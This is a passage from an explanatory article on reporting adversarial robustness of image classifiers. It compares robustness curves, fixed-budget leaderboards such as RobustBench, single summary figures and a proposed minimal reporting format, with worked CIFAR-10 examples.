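Full curves can also save work. More queries can only shorten the distances an attack finds, so they can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve at 12,000, there is no need to run the other 8,000. Scionis and colleagues show one such pair under L∞. They also warn that an area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones, and that users should consider which matters to them.

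### Why leaderboards fix the budget

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) addressed a different problem, that evaluations are error-prone and tend to overestimate robustness. They ran the same strong set of attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 120 models. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench ranks models by accuracy at perturbation budgets of 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. Scionis and colleagues still used these two budgets as their reference in 2026. If another evaluation has found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, the RobustBench site shows the lower figure, even when the difference is as small as 65.87% versus 65.88%. Croce and colleagues also invite outside researchers to submit attacks adapted to a particular defence.

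Fixing the budget avoids several of the problems with averages. If an attack fails, the image counts as robust at that budget, so the study needs no stand-in value for its distance. An image at distance 35 counts no more than one just beyond the budget. The test also needs few queries for weak models, since the attack can stop at its first success on each image. AutoAttack needed 192 queries under L∞ for one of Scionis and colleagues' held-out models, which had 0% robust accuracy, and 6,691 for another with 67.8%.

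The drawback is that the result depends on the chosen budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detectors recognise almost all the images that AutoAttack alters at that budget. This is a reason to report smaller budgets too, but it is weaker evidence that attacks of this size would fail in practice, since AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection and a real attacker might try to.

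A fixed-budget leaderboard is a good way to compare defences that all claim robustness at that budget. It would be more useful to other readers if it added two or three columns for different budgets, such as half and twice the standard one.

### Reading a paper that gives one figure

Many papers report neither a curve nor results at several budgets. The table applies to figures obtained from an attack, so the distances are upper bounds on the minimal distances. It uses m for a mean, M for a maximum and s for a success rate.

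| The paper reports | A reader may conclude | A reader should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Only a mean, m | If m covers all images: a change of size m or less breaks at least one image, and robust accuracy at ε is at most m/ε | Whether m includes failed attacks and misclassified images; accuracy at the budget of interest |
| Only a maximum, M | If every attack succeeded: robust accuracy at M is zero | The success rate, the number of images, the median, and a second attack on the farthest image |
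| A success-only mean, m, and a success rate, s | Robust accuracy at ε is at most (1 − s) + sm/ε | The cap, the distances for single images, and the median with failures counted as infinite |

The bound in the last row counts every image on which the attack failed as robust and applies the ceiling m/ε to the rest. With s = 90% and m = 0.5, robust accuracy at ε = 1.0 is at most 10% + 45% = 55%.

Scionis and colleagues' 2026 table of DOI scores makes a good exercise because a DOI is a mean distance divided by a constant. These are three of their CIFAR-10 models under L2, at 12,000 queries. The last column comes from a separate table in the same paper.

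| Model | Trained against | DOI (place out of 20) | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | L1 | 73.9% (3rd) | 62.2% (14th) |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 60.4% (7th) | 58.9% (15th) |
| C19 | L∞ | 59.5% (8th) | 70.3% (5th) |

A reader can conclude from the DOI alone that C8's mean found distance is 24% larger than C19's (73.9/59.5 = 1.24). C9's is 1.5% larger than C19's, which is too small a difference to rank the two. If the distances have a standard deviation of about half their mean, the standard error of a single mean over 1,000 images is about 1.6% of that mean.

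The DOI doesn't show which model to use against an attacker limited to 0.5, so readers also need the accuracy at that budget. This accuracy reverses the DOI's ranking, with C19 withstanding the attacks on 81 more images per thousand than C8 and 114 more than C9. Since C8 has the larger area under its curve, its curve must be above C19's elsewhere, presumably at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues plot the curves for C9 and C19, which cross beyond 0.5.

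The DOI also gives no absolute distance, so a reader can't compute the ceiling m/ε. And without low quantiles, they can't tell how close the most fragile images are to the boundary.

### A minimal report

Most of these gaps would close if studies reported the following:

- the robustness–perturbation curve, starting at ε = 0 and continuing until it reaches zero or the cap, because readers can take from it the accuracy at their own budget and, if it reaches zero, the mean;
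- the success rate as a count, such as 962 of 1,000, because it shows how many distances are missing;
- low quantiles, such as the 1st, 5th and 10th percentiles, because they describe the images that an attacker would break first (with 1,000 images, the 1st percentile rests on about ten of them and the minimum on one);
- the median over all attacked images, because a few failures or very distant images can't move it far;
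- the maximum, or "above the cap" if any attack failed, because it gives the budget that broke every image and can expose a bad run;
- the number of images, because the maximum grows with it and the other figures become more precise;
- the treatment of failed attacks and of images misclassified from the start, because either can reverse a ranking;
- the norm and the pixel scale, because without them the distances have no meaning.

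To this one should add the attack's name, library and settings, given how far apart two versions of APGD can be. For models A and B, with exact distances, the figures fit into a small table:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Images, all correct before the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Norm and pixel scale | L2, 0 to 1 | L2, 0 to 1 |
| Successful attacks | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 | 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% |
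| 10th percentile | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Better still, a study can publish the distance for every image. For 1,000 images, the file is a few kilobytes, and readers can use it to compute any of these figures or to combine the distances with those from another attack.
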